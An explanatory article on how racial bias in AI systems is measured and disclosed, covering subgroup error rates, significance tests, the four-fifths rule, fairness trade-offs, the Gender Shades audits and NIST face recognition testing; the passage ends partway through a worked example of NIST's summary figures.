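# Testing AI systems for racial bias and disclosing their error rates

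## How racial bias in an AI system is measured

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, screen job applicants, guide medical care and answer questions. Some systems work worse for some racial groups than for others. A face recognition program may mistake two strangers for the same person more often when both are Black than when both are white, and a hiring program may recommend a smaller share of Black applicants than of white ones. Engineers and lawyers commonly call such a difference racial bias, whether or not anybody intended it. The organisation that builds a system is its developer, and the one that uses it on people, such as a police force, employer or hospital, is its deployer. Either can look for bias and publish what it finds or keep it private.

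To measure racial bias in an AI system, a tester has to run it on many people from each group and compare how often it errs for each. This kind of structured test is called a bias audit. A single decision is not enough to show bias, because a program that wrongly rejects one Black applicant also makes mistakes about white applicants. A subgroup error rate is how often the system errs for one group, such as Black women, rather than for everyone in the test.

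### Where the gaps come from

Most of these systems learn from examples. The developer of a face recognition program trains it on many photographs, adjusting it until it scores pictures of the same person as similar and pictures of different people as dissimilar. If most of the photographs show white faces and few show Black or Asian ones, the program is worse at telling Black or Asian faces apart. Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, reported in 2019 that many of them wrongly matched Asian faces more often than white faces, but that some algorithms from Asian countries had no such large gap. Patrick Grother, who led the work, called training data one possible connection, though his team had not studied causes.

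Poor images are another source of bias. In dim light or a bad photograph, software may fail to detect a face at all, and it fails more often for some groups than for others. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes a 2025 study, funded in part by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which some current systems detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects and about 76% of darker-skinned ones. Those systems used older, nonproprietary methods and were tested in particular real-world scenarios, so the result is not an estimate for the industry. Software cannot compare a face it has not detected, so a tester who counts errors only among detected faces will leave out the people for whom the system works worst.

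Bias can also come from what the developer trains the system to predict. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are sickest, but its records show only how much it spent on each one, so the developer trains a program to predict spending. If doctors have spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program will rank Black patients as healthier than they are. More data will not fix this, because the program may already predict spending accurately for everyone. A test that compares the predictions with actual spending will not detect the bias either. A hiring program that learns from past managers' choices has the same problem if those managers were unfair.

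### Two kinds of error and a threshold

A face recognition program turns each face into a mathematical template and gives each pair of templates a similarity score. The developer or the deployer sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score is above it. Hiring programs often work similarly, recommending applicants who score above a threshold.

Two kinds of error follow. In face recognition, a false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Each has its own rate:

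- The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the system wrongly marks positive. If a tester runs 10,000 pairs of photos of different people and the program declares 50 of them matches, the rate is 0.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of true positives that the system misses. If the tester runs 1,000 pairs that do show one person and the program rejects 30, the rate is 3%.

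Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but causes the system to miss more genuine ones, and lowering it does the opposite. A published error rate is therefore useful only if the developer also states the threshold at which it holds, and a deployer that changes the threshold can no longer rely on the developer's figures.

A single threshold can also affect groups unequally. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 study, also done with Homeland Security funding, of 158 face recognition systems, 99% of which gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants. If one group's genuine matches score lower, a single threshold will reject more of them.

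How much an error matters depends on the use. When a phone compares its owner's face with one stored photo, a false negative means the owner only has to try again. When police search a database for an unknown face, a false positive puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny, as Grother pointed out. Testers of such searches therefore report a false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that still return someone above the threshold.

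### What an average hides, and how many people a test needs

If a system errs for 2% of the people in a group that makes up 90% of its users, and for 6% of the other 10%, its average error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%. A developer that publishes only the average gives a figure that is close to the truth for the large group but far too low for the small one, whose error rate is two and a half times as high. The average can even improve while the gap widens. If the developer cuts the large group's error rate to 1% and does nothing for the small group, the average falls to 1.5%, but the small group's error rate goes from three times the large group's to six times.

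Separate rates for each group solve this only if the test is big enough. Every sample contains some luck, and statisticians use a *z* score to judge how far luck could explain a difference. They divide the observed gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

*z* = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two groups' error rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people tested in each group, and *r* is the error rate of both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when *z* is above about 2 or below about −2, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups' true error rates were the same.

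With 100 people from each group, the system above makes two errors in one group and six in the other. The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the four-point gap gives a *z* of about 1.4. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. With 1,000 people from each group, the counts are 20 and 60 and the standard error drops to about 0.9 points. This raises *z* to about 4.6, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

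A developer that tests 100 people per group and reports "no significant difference" has learned very little, because a test of that size could easily miss a threefold gap in error rates. A tester who draws users at random needs about 10,000 of them to get 1,000 from a group that makes up 10% of users, and needs even more for a smaller group such as older Black women. Deliberately recruiting extra people from the smaller groups is cheaper.

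In a very large test, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. With a million people per group, error rates of 2.0% and 2.1% give a *z* of about 5, although hardly anyone would act on a difference of one error per thousand people. Readers therefore need to know both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it.

### Comparing who gets selected

To calculate error rates, a tester must know the correct answer for each case. This is easy enough with photographs but often impossible with job applicants, because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done. Employers and their auditors therefore often compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the system recommends, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and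 Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of a system that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, which makes the impact ratio for Black applicants 67/90, or 74%.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978, federal agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a gap large enough to call for legal scrutiny (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Adverse impact is not a finding of discrimination. In court, an employer can still defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the people suing can answer that a less discriminatory method would have served as well.

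Raghavan and Kim, a computer scientist and a law professor, think developers rely far too heavily on the four-fifths rule. Courts have generally declined to treat it as the legal test. Its main statistical defect is that it does not account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of male and 20% of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact on men. The larger firm's gap is better evidence, but its *z* is still only about 1.6 by the formula above. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) ran simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* and found that the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ at all.

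The ratio can also make a gap look small. If a system correctly serves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio of the success rates is 0.96, well above four-fifths, even though the system fails the second group three times as often. A developer can also tune a system to pass. For example, a program could reach a ratio of 0.8 by recommending some Black applicants at random, without identifying the good candidates among them.

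In June 2026 the US Justice Department advised the EEOC that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer has a reason to make decisions by race to even out the results. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids discrimination in employment.

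The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December. Even if it issues one, Title VII still lets private plaintiffs sue over practices with unequal effects, and some states and cities have their own rules, so employers will probably keep calculating impact ratios for some time.

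### Why a developer has to choose

One might hope to avoid all this by making a system equally good for every group on every measure. In many cases that is mathematically impossible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with a short identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group for whom what the system predicts is true, such as the share of defendants who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people marked positive who really are positive.

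The identity follows from counting. The system correctly marks a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group as positive. For each of these true positives, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who are truly negative, gives the false positive rate.

Now suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, but that the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers come out like this:

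| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, marked high risk | 300 | 180 |
| People who would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, marked high risk | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet a person who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to get the label in group A as in group B. If the developer raised group B's false positive rate to 40% to match group A's, the label would be correct for 60% of the people who receive it in group A but only 39% in group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

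The problem came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) described their investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. They found that the score was similarly accurate for Black and white defendants but made very different mistakes. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. A rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, denied that this showed racial bias. Chouldechova then showed that a gap in error rates was unavoidable, because a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups while their recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

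Those reoffending rates are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in ProPublica's data, which Chouldechova also used. Correcting it lowered the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changed the predictive values, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Those are calculated separately among people who did not reoffend and people who did, so an error in the proportion who reoffended affects them much less.

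Which error rate a developer should equalise depends on what happens to the people the system flags. If a high-risk score brings a longer sentence, the false positive rate matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended. Courts may care more about missed reoffenders, and Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false positive. Some risk scores, however, are used to decide who gets extra support, and a false positive may then benefit the person. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and the identity supports this view because it does not determine which inequality a developer should accept.

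Differences in base rates do not explain every gap in error rates between racial groups. Whether two photographs show the same person does not depend on how often members of a group commit crimes or repay loans. If a face recognition program has a higher false positive rate for Black faces at the same threshold, and the photographs are comparable, base rates do not explain the gap, and the developer can try to reduce it.

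### When to test, who does it and who sees the results

Developers can first test a system for racial bias before launch, when they can still change the training data, the target or the threshold, and nobody has yet suffered from an error. Raghavan and Kim add that they can use information during development that is no longer available afterwards, which lets them try measures that reveal more than a comparison of selection rates. However, the people in the test may differ from those on whom the deployer will use the system, and the test photographs may be clearer than images from a poor street camera.

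Off-market evaluation, which means testing a system while it is not on sale or while nobody acts on its output, deals with part of that problem. A hospital can run a program silently on its real patients while doctors decide as they did before, then compare the program's output with the doctors' decisions. A deployer that already uses a system can suspend it and test it during the pause. Either way, the tester gets realistic conditions and the system's mistakes don't harm any patient or suspect, but the developer or deployer has to wait for the system's benefits and any income from it.

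Testing after release can include far more people, and they are the people the system is actually used on. By then, though, its errors affect them, and some errors will never be discovered because nobody follows up the people the system turned down. A result also goes out of date when the developer updates the system or the deployer changes the threshold.

Developers can test their own systems. They know the systems best and have the most to lose from a bad result, but they often lack data on people's race. A developer or deployer can also hire an auditor, who may depend on that client for data as well as the fee. A public body can test many developers' systems on the same data. NIST does this with algorithms that developers submit, but it does not test the finished commercial products that use them. Outside researchers can also test a product without asking its developer, as they did in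 the 2018 audit of commercial face analysis.

The results may go to a regulator, a buyer or the public. A regulator can demand details that a developer would not publish, such as trade secrets, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to act on them. A buyer can compare products and reject a bad one, or set a safer threshold, provided the report gives error rates by group at the threshold the buyer plans to use. Publishing the results reaches the people the system is used on and lets other researchers check the work, but it also gives lawyers and competitors material to use against the developer. Many results go to none of these audiences. The National Law Review article recommends that US employers analyse their own hiring data through their lawyers, under attorney-client privilege, because a candid self-assessment could otherwise become evidence in a lawsuit.

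## An outside audit that named companies: Gender Shades

In 2017 IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which markets its service as Face++, were selling programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. None published its program's results on standard tests. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that all three programs made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about anyone else. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research by the time the paper came out, so she had a tie to one of the audited companies.

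The companies sold the programs as online services that took in a photo and returned the label "male" or "female". The auditors could therefore test them as ordinary customers, without seeing any code or getting help from the companies. Guessing sex is a form of facial analysis, which means describing a face. Face recognition is a different task, and a program can be good at one and bad at the other.

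### Building a balanced test set

Earlier test sets contained too few darker-skinned women for anyone to notice the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two of them. IJB-A, a US government set meant to be geographically diverse, had photos of 500 public figures, 79.6% of them lighter-skinned. In Adience, a 2014 set for classifying sex and age, 86.2% were lighter-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, so a program that got a third of them wrong would lose only about 1.5 points of overall accuracy. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, gave Congress figures for seven prominent face datasets, in which between 64% and 95% of the faces were lighter-skinned. Some dataset makers had also used face detection software to collect their pictures, so any face the software missed never entered the test.

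Buolamwini and Gebru built a better test set from portraits of members of national parliaments, who are public figures and whose portraits are published on government websites under permissive licences. They chose six countries with many women in parliament, three with mostly darker-skinned populations (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three with mostly lighter-skinned populations (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). The resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark covers 1,270 people, of whom 21.3% are darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

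The auditors labelled faces by skin type instead of race. Racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people within one category can look very different, so a test on lighter-skinned Black Americans could miss errors on darker faces. Skin type also affects the photograph, because default camera settings often suit lighter skin.

Gender Shades used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including both authors, labelled the photos, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru then counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. This grouping made one-step errors in judging skin from photographs less likely to matter. They acknowledged that the scale is crude, since three of its six types can describe people whom others see as white. They used names, titles such as Mr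 or Ms, and appearance to label sex.

### What the programs got wrong

The auditors ran the test in April and May 2017. These are the shares of each group that the programs labelled with the wrong sex:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
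| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would not have known that Microsoft's program, which was right about 94% of the time overall, was less accurate for some groups. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Buolamwini told Congress that the error rate reached 47% for women with some of the darkest skin types, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

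Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large. Microsoft's program was wrong about roughly 56 of 271 darker-skinned women and 5 of 296 lighter-skinned women, which gives a *z* of about 7. The auditors had to combine skin type with sex to see who was affected. Face++'s program did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so a comparison by skin type alone would have suggested a problem for darker-skinned people in general, when nearly all of it affected darker-skinned women.

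Some of the African portraits were lower in resolution and more varied in pose, which might have explained the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent portraits and members of many skin types, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the zero for that group is imprecise, but the gap between the two groups of women still gives a *z* of nearly 3.

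Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish why the programs failed. The companies had not described their training data, and they thought skin colour might not be the whole explanation. The training photographs may also have contained too few people with similar facial features, or too few women who presented themselves in similar ways. The portraits were posed and mostly well lit, so the auditors expected error rates on everyday photographs to be higher.

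### Telling the companies first

Buolamwini and Gebru adapted a procedure from computer security called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to respond, and then publishes whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. The bias audit went through the same steps:

1. The auditors documented the errors, using the results from spring 2017.
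2. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public.
3. The companies had a little over seven weeks to reply or start on a repair.
4. On 9 February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the findings and linked to the published paper, which named all three. Buolamwini presented it at a conference on 24 February.
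5. She published the response along with the criticism, presenting IBM's results for its updated program at the time of the release.

Earlier auditors had often kept companies anonymous or tested only one. Anonymous results put no public pressure on any one company. Naming several rivals adds commercial pressure, because once one fixes its product, the others look worse.

### The follow-up

On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, ran the same test on the three services again. They also tested Amazon's Rekognition and a service from a small company called Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported the results the following January.

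| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% | no test | 6.60% |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% | no test | 8.66% |

At the three named companies, errors for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy also rose, so the companies reduced these errors without making the programs worse for other people. All three programs still did worst on darker-skinned women, and IBM's misclassified one in six of them. Amazon's and Kairos's programs made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

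The repairs were fairly quick. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

### Did the publicity cause the repairs?

Two of the companies, IBM and Microsoft, referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is direct evidence that the audit mattered. IBM also said its contact with Buolamwini had informed a new database of a million face images, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019).

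The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had tested their programs in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Amazon's overall error rate in August 2018 was already lower than IBM's or Megvii's had been before the audit. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the auditors did not choose at random which ones to name. They picked the first three partly for their market share, Amazon because police used its product, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had an error rate of 22.5% for darker-skinned women six months later. Perhaps knowing about the problem without being named was not enough, or a small company needed more time.

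It is also hard to separate the effect of naming companies publicly from that of telling them the findings privately. IBM released its new version only two weeks after the *New York Times* article, so it must have done much of the work while the findings were still private. But IBM knew they would be published, and a private notice without that prospect might have achieved less.

It is also unclear whether the programs improved in general or only on this test. The auditors had not given their test set to any company, but the paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM built a replica. A company could have tuned its program to official portraits while it remained inaccurate on ordinary snapshots. Raji and Buolamwini raised this possibility and suggested testing on a separate balanced set.

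IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted whichever label the program gave the higher score. Leaving out uncertain answers removes many of the hardest faces, and in the first audit the confidence of IBM's program was lowest for darker-skinned women. The follow-up audit had a similar weakness because it left out faces that a program failed to detect.

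The audit very probably prompted the repairs at IBM and Microsoft. It is much less certain how much of that effect came from the publicity and how far the improvement extended beyond portraits.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon responded within days. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division, AWS, replied in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that the researchers had used facial analysis to judge face recognition, a separate feature with different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also criticised journalists for confusing the two.

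Wood added that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold and had tested an outdated version, which Amazon had improved significantly in November 2018. Amazon had tested the new version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how well it classified their sex. It had also tested face recognition by comparing parliamentary portraits with a million other faces, and found no false positives at a threshold of 99%, the level it recommended to police.

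Buolamwini replied in a long post, which Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises. She argued that developers should check every face-analysis system for bias, and that police can use sex classification to narrow a search. Some customers keep using old versions, and she asked how many had switched to the new one. Amazon had not described the people in its test set well enough for outsiders to judge the result. She pointed out that a program can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. The recommended confidence threshold offered little protection if police ignored it. A spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office, a Rekognition customer, told the news site Gizmodo: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

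Amazon was right that the audit had not measured false matches. A program that gets the sex of 31% of darker-skinned women wrong may mistake them for one another at a very different rate. But although Amazon's own test used a sample of reasonable size, the company published no error rate for any group, and it sorted people by ethnicity, which can hide errors on the darkest skin. It also gave no false negative rate, without which a lack of false positives at a strict threshold means little. Later in 2019, NIST reported racial gaps in face recognition itself, so the concern was not confined to facial analysis.

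About 45 researchers from industry and universities sided with the auditors in an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

### The sales suspensions of 2020

In her May 2019 testimony, Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until it had put rules in place. Congress did not act, but three companies did in June 2020, amid protests over the killing of George Floyd, a Black man, during an arrest in Minnesota. IBM's chief executive wrote to Congress that the company would stop selling face recognition. According to Fortune (2020), Amazon followed within days with a one-year moratorium on police use, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft reaffirmed that it would not let police use its product until there was a federal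 law.

The audit was one of several pressures behind these decisions. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested Rekognition and found that it matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots, and some of Amazon's investors had urged the company to stop selling to police. The investors cited Gender Shades in their letter. Amazon and Microsoft both linked their pauses to legislation, not to a required error rate for each group.

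IBM's decision applied to every customer and seems to have lasted. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, from the Algorithmic Justice League, the organisation Buolamwini founded, reports that IBM no longer makes face recognition or facial analysis software, and that Microsoft decided to retire sex classification, the feature the audit had tested, in 2023. Microsoft's condition for selling to police still appears to be unmet. In September 2026, members of Congress reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from acquiring face recognition, according to Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*.

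Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). After a Justice Department disclosure about the FBI's use of Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson denied to Computer Weekly that the company had relaxed the moratorium, and said it covers police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. That is narrower than a ban on all police use of facial recognition. A former employee has since alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the technology to UK police, which the company denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

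Amazon's promise, as worded, does not cover military customers. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for face recognition and analysis of Palestinians (as relayed by Hürriyet Daily News, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*).

### Newer test sets and the problem of consent

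The Algorithmic Justice League has withdrawn the original test photographs because European data protection law now covers many of them, and it has decided to release only the programs' answers. IBM's million-image database had a more serious problem, because the people in it had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset, although IBM took the pictures from Flickr under licences that allowed reuse. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, Sony's head of AI governance, complains that developers who wanted to check for bias often had to use unethically collected photographs.

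In response, her team at Sony released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who come from more than 80 countries according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony collected the photographs. Sony vetted ten data suppliers and hired four, which recruited adults to send in photos of themselves in everyday settings. Every participant signed a consent form and earned at least the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw later, and Sony then removes their pictures and tells everyone who downloaded the set to delete the old version.

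The participants reported their own ancestry, age, pronouns and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph, as Buolamwini and Gebru had. The dataset also records hairstyle, lighting, camera and pose. A developer who finds that a program fails more often for one group can check whether hairstyle or lighting explains the difference.

The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total is about $380 per person, not counting the time of 25 Sony staff. Sony wanted equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but recruited too few older people and too many people of African and Asian ancestry. People with lighter skin are underrepresented, whereas the usual problem is too few people with darker skin.

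Divided evenly into 50 groups, FHIBE's 1,981 people would make only about 40 per group. With groups that small, the difference between error rates of 5% and 20% would barely exceed what chance could explain, and several photos of the same person add less information than photos of different people. FHIBE is better suited to comparing broad groups, such as people of African and European ancestry, than to finding a moderate gap that affects only older African women.

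Sony's researchers compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and concluded that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent, according to Nature Asia. They also used it to test a range of existing AI models on tasks such as detecting faces, checking whether two photos show the same person and answering questions about pictures. In the AIhub interview, Xiang says they found many biases that earlier research had not documented.

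FHIBE is public, so developers could tune their systems to it, as they could with the parliamentary portraits. Sony's terms allow training on it only to develop ways of detecting or reducing bias, but Hutiri and Hoag state that the company will not track how people use the data. The terms also forbid using FHIBE to infer anyone's gender or race, so an auditor could not use it to repeat Gender Shades. Because they forbid evaluating tools for law enforcement as well, a company that sells face recognition to police could not use it to test that product.

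## A standing public test: face recognition at NIST

Developers voluntarily send their face recognition algorithms to NIST, which runs them on government photographs and publishes the results under each developer's name. The developers do not hold the photographs, so it is hard for them to tune their systems to the test. The programme runs continuously, and developers can enter a new algorithm every four months, so anyone can check whether a company that did badly has improved. The programme is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), but older reports call it the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT).

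### One-to-one matching and one-to-many search

NIST tests algorithms on two tasks. In one-to-one matching, an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. In one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a whole database to identify the person. Search is harder because the algorithm has to reject every wrong person in the database, and each comparison is another chance to make a mistake.

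NIST calls the false positive rate in one-to-one matching the false match rate (FMR). If an algorithm searches a database by comparing the photograph with each of *N* people in turn, its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

The term 1 − FMR is the chance of correctly rejecting one stranger, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance of rejecting all *N*. When *N* × FMR is well below 1, FPIR is close to *N* × FMR. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide last updated in December 2025, gives the example of a casino that looks for 500 known cheats with an algorithm that has an FMR of one in a million. The system would wrongly flag about one honest visitor in 2,000, or five a day if the casino has 10,000 visitors daily.

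A group can suffer more false matches even if it is a small part of the database. In another of NIST's examples, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of women but only one in 10 million pairs of men, and it never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database returns a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man who is not in it.

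Some search algorithms do not compare the photograph with every person in turn, and some keep their false positive identification rate roughly constant as the database grows. NIST therefore tests search separately instead of calculating its error rates from one-to-one results.

### The 2019 study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared error rates by race, sex and age for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry. The researchers used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had the person's race recorded. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a substitute for race and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

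In one-to-one matching, false positive rates for African American and Asian faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Among the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults. Some algorithms from Asia lacked the large gap for Asian faces, and several of these, all Chinese, reversed it, with low false positive rates for East Asians. False negative rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

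For one-to-many search, the team used 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for African American women. But some developers' highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. According to NIST, the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a buyer did not have to give up accuracy to get a smaller gap. Because results varied so widely between developers, Grother and his colleagues told deployers to find out how their own algorithm performs instead of relying on general statements about face recognition.

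Grother and colleagues also criticised how other researchers measured bias. Most deployed systems apply one threshold to everybody, but many academic studies had compared groups' false negative rates at the same false positive rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. This hides any gap in false positives, where Grother's team found the largest differences.

### How NIST measures the gaps now

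For each one-to-one algorithm, NIST sets a single threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. Developers use different scales for their similarity scores, so a common error rate makes their algorithms comparable. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* then gives false match rates for 50 groups, formed by combining five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. NIST calculates each rate from good portraits of different people in the same group, since hardly any algorithm would falsely match a young Polish man with an elderly Nigerian woman.

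NIST summarizes the 50 rates in several figures. The simplest is the worst group's rate divided by the best group's. Another is the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates, which for *n* groups is the *n*th root of their product. An international standard from 2024 requires testers to report this second figure, along with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

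Suppose an algorithm has these false match rates in four groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 comparisons | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The worst-to-best ratio is 8/1 = 8. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 2 × 8 = 16, which is 2, so the worst rate is 8/2 = 4 times the geometric mean.

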